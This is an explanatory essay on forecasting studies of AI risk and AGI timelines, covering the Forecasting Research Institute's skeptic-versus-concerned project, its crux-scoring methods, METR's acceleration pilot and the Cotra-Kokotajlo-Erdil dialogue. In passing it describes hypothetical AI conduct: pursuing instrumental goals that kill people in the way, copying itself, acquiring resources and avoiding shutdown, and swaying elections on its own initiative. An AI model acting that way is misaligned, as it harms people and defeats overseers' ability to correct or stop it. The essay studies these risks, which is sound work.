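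But the groups also disagreed about what goals a capable AI would have, and agreeing on a date for AGI would not settle this. Skeptics said that only a small share of possible goals would give an AI reason to get rid of humans, and that systems trained on human data would probably pick up human values. Concerned participants relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and preventing interference. An AI with no hostility toward people might then kill them because they were in the way.

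**Worldview.** A concerned participant with the alias Teshi gave the clearest account of this difference. Skeptics tended to treat survival as the default, listing the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplying their probabilities, which gives a small risk. Teshi and others treated extinction as the default, listing the things that must go right for humanity to survive and multiplying those probabilities, which gives a large risk. For example, four steps to extinction that are each 30% likely give a risk under 1%, while four conditions for survival that are each 80% likely give a risk of 59%.

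The skeptics' default view was that the world usually changes slowly and that people respond to danger. The concerned group based its default on a different precedent, pointing out that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, including large mammals on most continents. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary.

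The evidence that these differences go beyond AI is thin. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed them while reading arguments about AI, and did not test whether the same people reasoned the same way about other subjects. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary said that if the concerned group trusted long theoretical arguments only about AI, this might be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, while a doubter can point to the historical record. The organizers also wondered about personality differences, since the skeptics met more deadlines and answered more emails, but they left measuring these as a suggestion for future research.

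### Objections to the design

With eleven people in a group, the median is a single person's forecast. The organizers also picked the participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is not evidence of what experts or superforecasters in general think.

It is less clear whether the skeptics' refusal to change their views counts against the case for AI risk. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, a superforecaster from the earlier tournament argued that it did, because a long informal argument ought to persuade at least some careful people with no stake in it. A participant in the 2023 project objected that the organizers had selected the skeptics for not believing the argument. The participant also said that several members of the concerned group had forecasting records at least as good as the superforecasters', who had earned theirs on geopolitical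 questions that resolved within months.

One of the two domain experts among the skeptics thought the group's stable estimates were informative, since the skeptics might have found flaws in their early thinking and raised their estimates by a few points. That seems fair, but the evidence is modest because all eleven skeptics had already taken part in the tournament, and people who remain skeptical after four months of argument are more likely than most to remain so after two more.

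Open Philanthropy funded the project, helped choose the concerned participants, recommended reading to the skeptics and provided one of the experts who answered their questions. Any bias from this apparent conflict of interest should have pushed the skeptics towards greater concern, but their median forecast rose by only 0.02 percentage points. The conflict therefore gives little reason to doubt the main result, although Open Philanthropy's involvement may have made the concerned group less varied than worried researchers as a whole.

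The lack of a control group is a more serious problem, because the concerned group might have lowered its forecasts anyway. The skeptics' median could also have held steady because GPT-4 alarmed them and the policy response reassured them by about the same amount.

Commenters also disputed the definition of catastrophe. One estimated that it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they expected from AI takeover, because they thought that in a typical takeover the economy would grow enormously and the AI systems in charge would keep some humans alive. The organizers answered that they had tried to include a permanent dystopia but could not find satisfactory criteria for it, and that their concerned advisers had thought the narrower definition would cover enough. As a check, the organizers had also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within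 a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% among the concerned experts and 1% among the skeptics, a smaller ratio than for existential catastrophe but still a large gap.

Rosenberg, Karger, Tetlock and five colleagues published a version of the March 2024 report in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Tetlock's October 2025 CV lists it as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*. The 2024 report was called *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with a subtitle about the method's "potential and pitfalls". The new title drops "potential" and puts the change in beliefs first. It suits the results better, because the project produced stronger evidence of how little people changed their minds than of why they disagreed. But the 2024 report already included the conclusion that thoughtful people had engaged with each other for a long time and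 "converged very little".

In 2024, the organizers asked whether a future project might do better with fewer participants who worked especially well together, more time and meetings in person. Most of the project's questions resolve in 2030, when the two groups' short-run accuracy can be compared. The organizers left open how much a good record by then should increase trust in a forecast for 2100.

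## Which observations forecasters said would narrow the gap

The skeptics and the concerned group barely changed each other's minds in the 2023 project, but they recorded what would change them. They forecast the probability of 37 events, such as a year-long war between major powers, and the risk of an AI catastrophe if each one happened. All but one of the events had a deadline around 2030.

These answers also determine what a participant's risk estimate should be if the event doesn't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%, thinks a certain event is 20% likely, and would lower the risk to 6.2% if it happened. The two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 25%, so the estimate if the event doesn't happen must be (25 − 0.2 × 6.2) ÷ 0.8, or 29.7%. The organizers calculated all such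 estimates this way instead of asking participants for them.

The event is a crux for this participant because both outcomes are plausible and they lead to very different estimates. Alarming events often make poor cruxes because hardly anyone expects them. The median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters in quick succession, the second much larger than the first. But the median skeptic gave this only a 0.25% chance by 2030.

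### Two ways to score a question

The organizers wanted a score that combined the size of a change of mind with its likelihood. Their measure for one person is the value of information (VOI). If U is the catastrophe and C is the event, the formula is:

VOI = P(C) × D[P(U|C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U|not C), P(U)]

Here P(U|C) is the probability of U given that C happens. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between a new probability *q* and an old one *p*:

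D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)]

D is zero if the estimate doesn't change and grows as *q* moves away from *p*. In the example, using base-10 logarithms, D is 0.054 for the move from 25% to 6.2% and 0.0025 for the move from 25% to 29.7%. Weighting these by 20% and 80% gives a VOI of about 0.013.

That number means little by itself, so the organizers divided it by the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone at 25%, certainty is worth 0.244, and this crux is worth about 5% of that. *Conditional Trees*, a related study by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), explains that this percentage is the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer should remove on average. The organizers used logarithms because many skeptics' estimates were tiny, and they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often mattered more than one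 from 15% to 18%.

The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how far an answer should change the disagreement between two people. If their estimates are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is G = D(*a*, *b*) + D(*b*, *a*), and:

VOD = G now − [*c* × G if yes + (1 − *c*) × G if no]

The weight *c* combines their two probabilities for the event by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A question is a convergent crux if its VOD is positive and a divergent crux if it is negative.

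A nearly perfect convergent crux is possible in principle. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who gives AI-caused extinction a 1% chance, and Bob, who gives it 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely otherwise. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, with Alice giving it a 1% chance and Bob 44%. By 2030 they would know whether it had happened, and almost all of their disagreement would be gone. So two people have a good shared crux when they agree on what an event would imply but disagree about how likely it is.

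### The best shared crux

The best convergent crux the project found was a question about ARC Evals, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Participants estimated the chance that by the end of 2030 this group, or a similar one, would conclude that leading AI systems could devise effective plans for copying themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The organizers compared every skeptic with every concerned participant, which made 121 pairs. One of the two versions of this question was the strongest convergent crux for 49 of those pairs. No other question ranked first for more than seven pairs.

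The pair with the median result were Blake, a skeptic whose estimate was 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant whose estimate was 22.9%. Blake thought a yes was 15% likely, and Yael thought it was 31.5% likely. If the answer is yes, Yael's estimate rises to 30.5% and Blake's only to 0.22%, so the gap widens from 22.7 percentage points to about 30. If the answer is no, Yael's estimate falls to 19.4% and Blake's stays close to 0.2%, so the gap narrows to about 19 points.

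The compromise probability of a yes is about 22%. Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected gap at 21.48 points, down 5.35% from 22.7. That percentage comes from the logarithmic measure, and they seem to have applied it directly to the gap in points. Averaging the two gaps in points gives about 21.7. Either way, the best question they found would narrow the gap by only about one point on average.

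This small narrowing depends on whose probability of a yes one uses. With Yael's 31.5%, Yael's later estimates average 22.9%, the same as now, and the expected gap hardly changes. The gap narrows on average only because Blake thinks a yes is less likely, which gives a no more weight in the average.

A real demonstration of AI seeking power would mostly affect the skeptics. They gave little weight to theoretical arguments that AI would seek power, but a demonstration would raise their median estimate from 0.1% to 1%. They gave this only a 1% chance of happening, so they could expect it to narrow the gap only slightly.

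A "no" answer would mostly affect the concerned group, lowering its median from 25% to 22.8%. Its members expected dangerous abilities to emerge, so several more years of progress without them would be reassuring. A "yes" would leave the group's median at 25% because its members disagreed about what it would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others would be slightly relieved that evaluators could catch such abilities in time.

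Not all the skeptics accepted the question as a warning sign. One skeptic, James, pointed out that a system might have the three abilities only barely, and that a yes answer would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Most of the expected narrowing comes from a no answer, but the question cannot resolve to no before its deadline at the end of 2030.

### Questions that mattered to one group

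Most of the other leading questions would have changed the views of only one group. These are the groups' median answers for some of them:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
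| Experts accept an in-principle solution to making AI pursue human aims | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.00% / 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters think technology able to cause human extinction is over 90% likely by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
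| AI changes or heavily influences an election on its own initiative | 2% | 20% / 21% | 0.3% | 1.00% / 0.10% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the rows do not average out exactly as one person's answers would.

The concerned group cared most about progress in AI safety research, while the skeptics cared more about lethal technology and AI actually seeking power. This fits the skeptics' view that killing everyone is hard and that AI is unlikely to have that goal. A technical solution that lowered the concerned group's median to 2% would not change the skeptics' median.

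For both groups, the most valuable question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like them would change their minds. Deference may explain some of this, but Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were mainly treating their peers as a source of information. If people whose reasoning they trusted had changed their minds by 2030, something surprising must have come to light. A peer's change of mind can reflect any kind of evidence, including kinds nobody thought of in 2023, so it makes sense that this question was more valuable than questions about single events. But that breadth also makes it less useful to anyone hoping to settle the dispute, because they still wouldn't know which evidence to look for.

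The two groups also trusted different peers. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about safety researchers said the answer would not change their forecasts. Gus, a skeptic, wrote of these researchers that "if they don't convince me now, I am not sure I should be updating". This made it the most divergent question in the project. For example, Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, would fall to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic at one in a billion, would not move either way. Both thought the researchers were much more likely not to change their minds, so they should expect to end up about 33 points apart instead of 30.

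Rosenberg and colleagues found no overlap between the groups' top five questions, apart from the general theme of peers changing their minds. This result depends partly on the measure, since ranking questions by their share of a perfect answer instead of by raw VOI puts the question about dangerous abilities second for the skeptics, at 0.9%.

Hurried forecasts and small groups also make the rankings noisy. The organizers tested the rankings by drawing random samples from the participants. The concerned group's top few questions generally stayed at the top. The skeptics' top question ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the samples, but the order of most of their remaining questions appeared to be due to chance.

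Participants' own top questions look better than those at the top of the group rankings. The median concerned participant's best question was worth 5.3% of a perfect answer, and the median skeptic's 9.5%. But picking each person's highest score from more than 30 hurried answers tends to exaggerate how good that question is.

### Popular questions that hardly mattered

Six questions had no value for the median member of either group. One was whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and AI risk, and some noted that the US had grown about that fast in the 1980s and late 1990s. Another was whether AI would independently write five published review articles and five apps that reached Apple's top ten.

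Some of the six questions failed because of their wording. Both groups thought instrumental convergence was important, but did not think it mattered whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate it. One concerned participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another complained that the answer depended entirely on who was judging.

For the concerned group, the most valuable question was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, which was worth about 9% of a perfect answer. If output grew that fast, ten of the 22 participants would raise their estimate of the risk, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Those who would lower it reasoned that if very powerful AI was producing that much growth, people must have found a way to control it. The question was therefore a divergent crux, even though the groups' forecasts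 for growth itself were far apart.

Forecasters did not expect progress in AI capabilities to narrow the gap much more. The two groups' median probabilities that AI would be able to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030 were 65% and 70%. Learning whether this happened would have no informational value for the median skeptic, and for the median concerned participant it would have less than 0.5% of the value of a perfectly informative answer. An exception was a hundredfold drop, within a month, in the computing power needed to match the best performance on a major test. Nearly everyone thought this would be a bad sign because it would suggest that AI had learned to improve itself.

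McCaslin and colleagues provide more evidence that popular questions make poor cruxes. They interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, about what would change their estimates of extinction risk, and turned their answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters rated some of these alongside the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The top question was about whether AI systems would do things like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, but even it would provide only 3.6% of the information a perfect answer would. The ratings also came only from superforecasters, most of whom were skeptical about AI risk.

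### When answers arrive

Most of the 2023 questions resolve in 2030, and the participants' conditional forecasts imply that even some striking answers should hardly change their views on catastrophe. One question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or a Millennium Prize problem. The skeptics' median probability for this was 20%, and the concerned group's was 10%. If the answer was yes, the skeptics' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%.

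Another question was whether AI would forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters by 2030. The concerned group thought this 33% likely and the skeptics 19%. If it happened, the skeptics' median would rise only to 0.2%.

People may not respond to an answer as they predicted. A study of biological risk gave the Forecasting Research Institute a chance to see what happens after a surprising result. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 forecasters predicted the results of a 2025 trial that tested whether AI chatbots helped novices with laboratory work. Their median forecast was that 27% of the novices with chatbots would complete three core tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%.

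Sixty-five of the forecasters then gave a new estimate of the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% and the estimates became less spread out, though 30 forecasters did not change theirs. The forecasters had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results, so the results may not be the only reason for these changes.

### The 2025 pilot on faster AI progress

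The 2023 cruxes were about catastrophe. In August 2025 METR (formerly ARC Evals) published a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute on whether AI would greatly speed up its own development, a question closer to AGI timelines. Ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress took part.

The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a system with improvements in the methods. If a new system uses twice the computing power and its methods need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

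They then supposed that tests had shown AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%, which narrowed the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5. Supposing success on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, made little difference to either group's forecasts, since many participants already expected AI to master it by 2027.

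METR concluded that seeing whether AI could compete with humans on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. This seems right if the answer is yes, which would narrow the gap to 2.5 points. But forecasters who would raise their estimates after a yes must lower them after a no. A no would therefore push the superforecasters below 8% and leave the experts at about 20%, slightly widening the gap. Medians do not follow this rule exactly, and the samples were tiny, but one should not expect an average gap of 2.5 points, because that figure assumes a yes.

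AI has since made progress on a different kind of long task. In 2026 Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that AI could often complete very large software engineering projects if the results were easy to check. The tasks it could finish half the time were around 20 times as long as those in METR's tests, while the author had expected them to be about four times as long. This progress doesn't meet the pilot's condition, because open-ended research has no such easy check.

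The groups still disagreed widely about how faster progress would affect the world. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median was over 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was under 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they supposed that progress accelerated threefold, or even tenfold, but the superforecasters had started so low that the gap did not close.

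This is partly because the two groups interpreted a threefold acceleration differently. The experts generally took it to mean that AGI had arrived and would cause huge changes in energy use. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI, and they thought physical limits and human intervention would probably keep AGI from having such effects. The survey included no debate, so neither group had to defend its interpretation to the other.

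## The November 2023 written dialogue between Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil

Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil had to defend their assumptions to each other, unlike the forecasters in METR's pilot. In November 2023 they spent three hours typing messages on the forum LessWrong, with Oliver Habryka moderating. Beforehand, each drew probability distributions for two questions. For the question about remote jobs, the medians were 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. The other question was when humanity or its descendants would use a thousand times as much energy as in 2023. Habryka described the curves as very rough, especially at both ends.

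Habryka began by asking each participant which of their beliefs the other two would most dispute. Cotra and Kokotajlo argued first, and Erdil's disagreement with both of them took up most of the second half. Habryka summarized the discussion as it went, and all three participants approved the last summary. It is therefore a reasonable guide to their views, though having each side write out the other's case would have been a stronger check. Nobody submitted new distributions at the end, so we can't tell whether three hours of argument moved anyone's median, but the dialogue shows much more clearly which beliefs produced the 36-year gap in their forecasts.

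The participants dropped the energy question early. Erdil was generally skeptical of arguments for wild conclusions, such as a thousandfold rise in energy use within 10 or 20 years. People can tell a compelling story for or against them, and he found it hard to judge how much weight to give either story. Kokotajlo thought explicit models and debates were a better guide to truth than how wild a conclusion seemed, but he did not know how to settle the point. They turned to remote jobs, where the same disagreement soon came back in a form that was easier to quantify.

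### A model based on compute

Cotra and Kokotajlo both forecast AGI mainly by estimating how much compute it would take to train and when developers would have that much. Cotra set out this approach in her 2020 report Bio Anchors, which based its guesses about the compute on comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Tom Davidson extended it in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023).

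The model starts with a probability distribution over how much compute, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), it would take to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. The distribution includes some probability that no amount would be enough. Better algorithms lower the requirement each year, while the largest training runs grow as hardware gets cheaper and companies spend more. Together, these two trends give the growth of effective compute, the measure that METR later used in its pilot.

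A rough date can then be calculated by division. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP, and Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Davidson's median requirement for AGI was 10³⁶ FLOP, which is 13 factors of ten higher. At a constant growth rate, reaching it takes 13 ÷ log₁₀(3.6), or about 23 years from 2020. Lowering the requirement a thousandfold brings the date forward by only about five years.

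Davidson's main addition was a feedback loop in which AI that can do some research tasks speeds up the research that leads to AI that can do all of them. Davidson guessed that AI able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks would make AI research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast, and that doing 100% of the tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. Kokotajlo considered the combined model the best available. He had looked at about half a dozen approaches in 2020, including polls of AI scientists and extrapolation of world output, and the others seemed worse the more he thought about them.

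### What even odds on the model do to a forecast

Erdil thought there was a 50% chance that he would look back in 30 years and judge that something like Davidson's model had captured all or most of the relevant considerations. He considered this a lot of confidence to place in one class of models. If he assumed the model was right, his forecast for remote jobs would be close to Cotra's. If it was wrong in important ways, he saw no other clear path to AGI, so he defaulted to the longer timescales that suit a technology people think is possible but have no concrete plan for building.

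This doubt can lengthen a median a great deal, even for someone who accepts every number in the model. Take an illustration with invented distributions. If the model is right, the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived halves every 13 years. If it is wrong, that chance halves only every 130 years. Someone who gives each case 50% then has this probability of still waiting after *t* years:

0.5 × 2^(−*t*/13) + 0.5 × 2^(−*t*/130)

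The median is about 34 years. It moves so far because the slow case adds little probability in the first few decades, so the total doesn't reach 50% until most of the fast case's probability has accumulated. With 80% confidence in the model instead of 50%, the median would be 17 years.

The same mixture gives a 34% chance of waiting more than 75 years and a 20% chance of waiting more than 175, close to Erdil's own figures of a third and a fifth. Doubt about the model could therefore explain most of the gap between Cotra's 13 years and Erdil's 40. But the 130 years in the illustration is a guess that happens to fit, and Erdil had no calculation of his own. When Kokotajlo asked why the remaining work should take 30 years after 2030 rather than 3 or 300, Erdil said he was essentially stating the betting odds he would accept on intuition. He thought 300 years was unlikely because hardware and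 economic growth over that long would make many things feasible that look hopeless over 20 or 30 years.

Cotra was more confident in scaling than Erdil. Her *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives an 80% chance that 2020 methods would produce transformative AI if developers scaled them up to a large but not astronomical amount of compute. In the dialogue she told Erdil that 50% was too low for such a broad hypothesis, which covers everything from agents built on language models to a simulation of evolution. She argued that someone might reasonably have started at even odds between "AI gets more interesting with more compute" and "AI stays dull until somebody has a deep insight", but that events should have moved them strongly towards the first.

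Erdil agreed about those two options but said the comparison missed his point. He expected more compute to make AI more interesting even in worlds where scaling never leads to AGI. To explain why he trusted his own reasoning less than the others seemed to trust theirs, he gave an example. He had once thought that the compute used by evolution was a solid upper limit on what AGI would need. He later realized he had failed to correct for the fact that only worlds where intelligence evolved contain anyone to ask the question, although the correction turned out to make no difference.

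I think Erdil's reply to Cotra works, but if AI would improve steadily whether or not the model is right, then steady improvement can't do much to change his mind. Evidence would have to come from the particular abilities he expected to lag behind.

### Why Cotra expected to wait longer than Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo opened by saying that his estimate of the compute AGI would need was a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's. He gave less weight to the comparison with the human brain, and he doubted that AI needed far more compute to learn tasks with slow feedback. Someone balancing a broom gets feedback in under a second, while someone running a company may wait months or years. He thought developers could train mostly on short tasks, and suggested 100 trillion short predictions plus, at most, 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each. If a short prediction counts as about a second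 of experience, the two parts need about the same compute, so adding the long tasks would only double the total. Training on 100 trillion of the long tasks would multiply it by a million.

Cotra now more or less agreed with him on both points. In 2020 she had thought that transformative AI would have to learn new skills efficiently, which might take a lot of training on long tasks. As she explained in the *Two year update*, she had since decided that automating AI research would be enough. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI developers that made the field move ten times as fast could build one in a year. This didn't explain why her median was still 13 years.

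One reason was that language models were bad at learning from examples within a session, which researchers call in-context learning. People had praised GPT-3 for translating a sentence into French after seeing a couple of examples. But it had already learned both languages in training, so the examples only showed that the task was translation. GPT-4 was better and could learn the rules of a new party game, though it was still far worse at this than at coding. Cotra thought developers could make up for the weakness by relying on the knowledge models gain in training and by having models write down lessons to look up later. She expected this to take larger models or more work.

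Cotra said much the same about robustness, meaning that a system doesn't behave erratically when it gets strange or hostile inputs. Computer vision had seemed almost good enough for self-driving cars five or ten years earlier, but the rare cases had then taken years more work. Kokotajlo replied that AI agents did not need to avoid every error as long as they noticed their mistakes and recovered. Cotra agreed, but wasn't sure agents would manage that within four years. Kokotajlo felt they agreed qualitatively and disagreed quantitatively, and Cotra thought that was basically right.

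Cotra also argued that when the choice is between "within four years" and "later", doubt about almost any point favors "later". When asked why this would not also apply to 20 years, she said there were many more examples of large, difficult changes to society over 20 years than over four. This is a fair warning about short forecasts, but it is weaker against someone who has already allowed for delays, as Kokotajlo said he had.

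They also discussed "schlep", their word for the tedious practical work of making AI useful. The products Cotra had pictured for 2021 had arrived in 2023. Kokotajlo admitted that he had made the same mistake, partly by assuming that at least one company would eagerly take the fastest route to AGI. He now thought the bottleneck for the next five years might well be effort and conviction inside the companies rather than compute. But he thought this added only a few years and did not change how much compute AGI would need. He also assumed that governments and cautious companies would delay AGI by no more than a year, while Cotra counted regulation and worries about bad publicity among the many things that might slow progress.

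Kokotajlo expected the companies to automate much of the practical work. He did not believe it would take ten years, or a 10,000-fold increase in training compute, to get from GPT-4 to an AI that could work like a remote OpenAI engineer thinking at ten times human speed. A 10,000-fold increase sounded about right to Cotra, since it was less than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6.

Habryka asked what good such engineers would do if progress came mainly from more compute. Erdil estimated that better algorithms had been doubling effective compute about once a year, and Kokotajlo credited them with roughly half of all progress. Kokotajlo, then on a capabilities team at OpenAI, thought the team could go about ten times faster with the engineers he had in mind. Cotra expected a tenfold speed-up only after companies had spent some time fitting the first systems into their work and improving them.

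A simple calculation supports Cotra's caution. Suppose a research project spends half its time on engineering and half waiting for experiments. Making the engineering ten times as fast cuts the total time to 55%, so the project goes about 1.8 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require almost everything to become faster. Kokotajlo knew better than the others what slowed research at OpenAI, but he was reluctant to discuss the weaknesses he saw in current algorithms or the ways around them, so the others could not check part of the evidence behind his forecast, which was the shortest.

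### Cheap compute and one bit of evidence

Until recently, companies had trained AI on what Cotra called "chump change", so they could still enlarge their training runs quickly by spending more on readily available chips. The participants called this room for quick growth a compute overhang. Cotra expected a single training run to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. After that, growth would depend on new data centers, new chip factories and more of the machines used in them, all of which take time to build. She gave a 25% chance that AI able to replace 99% of remote jobs would arrive by that point. Kokotajlo thought AGI would more likely than not arrive before the overhang ran out.

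The overhang can turn a small disagreement about compute into a large one about dates. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it increases tenfold in 1.8 years. If growth then slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the next tenfold increase would take almost six years. So if one person thinks AGI requires slightly less compute than will be available when the overhang ends, and another thinks it requires slightly more, their forecasts can be many years apart. Habryka pointed out that this might make Cotra and Kokotajlo look further apart than they were.

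The overhang may also have lasted longer than Cotra expected. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecasts that compute growth will start slowing in about four years, around 2029 rather than 2026 or 2027.

Cotra found it hard to argue over whether a probability was 25% or 50%, a difference she described as "literally one bit of evidence" that one of them saw and the other didn't. One bit is a factor of two, but moving from 25% to 50% changes the odds from 1:3 to 1:1, which requires evidence three times as likely if Kokotajlo is right as if he is wrong, or about 1.6 bits. Her point still stands, because a hunch about how often AI agents will break down could easily supply that much, and nobody can show in an afternoon that a hunch deserves half or twice the weight.

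### Hofstadter's law

Cotra and Erdil both thought that Kokotajlo's forecast left too little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that things always take longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil thought Cotra's did too, to a lesser extent. Erdil allowed for the law by multiplying an estimate, unless he had strong subject-specific reasons not to, whereas Kokotajlo preferred to add about three years.

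Kokotajlo argued that the law describes the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long it will take to carry out a series of steps they have imagined, and that it doesn't apply to forecasts that extend a trend. Nobody, he said, halves the slope on a graph of exponential improvement in computer chips to be safe. He thought the scenarios in which AGI came very soon were based mostly on imagined steps and the later ones mostly on trends, so he lengthened only the early ones. He could easily see AGI arriving in 2025, about two years away, and doubled those two years to get 2027. Adding 15 years for the same reason seemed very implausible to him.

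Cotra's 2020 report is a useful test because she nearly halved a slope in it. Her main source on algorithms found that the compute needed for a fixed image-recognition result halved every 16 months. She suspected that progress on such a narrow task overstated progress towards transformative AI, so she assumed a halving time of about two and a half years. According to Astral Codex Ten, this meant improvement of about 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. At that rate, the rough calculation above gives 2033 instead of 2043. The 16-month trend was also too slow, but her adjustment made the forecast worse.

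An older forecast gives Erdil's side more support. Cotra had praised the roboticist Hans Moravec as one of the few people whose compute-based forecasts now looked good. As Erdil understood it, Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain around 2010. If that happened in 2037, around Cotra's median, it would have taken about twice as long as Moravec expected. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) adds that Moravec changed the date to 2040 in 1999. It also mentions Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who used the same kind of reasoning in about 2000 to predict AGI in the late 2020s. The project, of which Kokotajlo is a member, considers this a surprisingly good record.

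Forecasts based on compute trends have been wrong in both directions, which is a reason to widen their ranges at both ends rather than multiply them all by a fixed factor. Doubling everyone's median would also move Kokotajlo to 8 years and Cotra to 26, widening the gap between them from 9 years to 18. Cotra's median would have to triple to reach Erdil's 40.

Kokotajlo's exemption of trends from Hofstadter's law has limits too. A trend can show when the compute will be available, but forecasters still have to guess how much is enough and how long it will take to turn a trained model into a dependable remote worker. Those guesses involve the sort of imagined steps that the law applies to. Trends also end, and the trend toward cheaper compute eventually must too.

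In December 2025 Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's own trend-based model, also adjusted its forecast. He moved his median for the full automation of coding from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. This added about a year and a half to a five-year forecast, which looks closer to Kokotajlo's correction than to a doubling.

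### Erdil's median world and the video-game test

Kokotajlo asked what would happen if AI kept improving without transforming the economy. In Erdil's median world, training runs would reach 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP in five to ten years and then run into supply limits. Software would keep improving, but more slowly. AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years (it did so in under two), and in ten years a single AI company might earn around $30 billion a year. The AI industry would resemble the technology industry of 2023, valuable but not transformative, though it might speed up economic growth a little.

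Erdil did not think even 10³⁰ FLOP would produce systems able to take over most human work. He expected them to be very good at some things and strangely incompetent at others, and was struck by reports that GPT-4 could not play tic-tac-toe properly. He thought AI systems working as engineers in 2030 might still lose track during long chains of reasoning, fail to debug complex code that ran too slowly, or have a poor sense of which research was promising. Kokotajlo answered that current systems already had all these faults, that they would shrink quickly, and that AI without good research judgment could still speed things up by doing the engineering. Cotra found both scenarios plausible, giving a 15% chance to Erdil's or something slower and a 25% chance to Kokotajlo's or something faster.

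Cotra suggested that much of Erdil's doubt was about transfer learning. Human brains evolved for life on the savannah, yet they can also run companies and build rockets. Language models were generalizing further than skeptics had expected in 2020, but still far less than humans do. She asked Erdil to imagine that in 2025, an AI that had learned to play platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels could play its first first-person shooter decently after the equivalent of an hour's practice. Erdil said he would "probably update substantially towards agreeing with you".

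Cotra had described a similar test in a footnote to the *Two year update*, where she also explained why an existing system, EfficientZero, did not pass. EfficientZero had learned how simple video games work from about two hours of play, which some people compared with how long a person takes to learn a game. But it then used a search procedure to choose its moves, so it had learned only facts like "the paddle moves left to right", which a person watching the screen would grasp within a minute. The new test avoids this problem by requiring the AI to play an unfamiliar kind of game, though the result means little if its training included anything close to a shooter.

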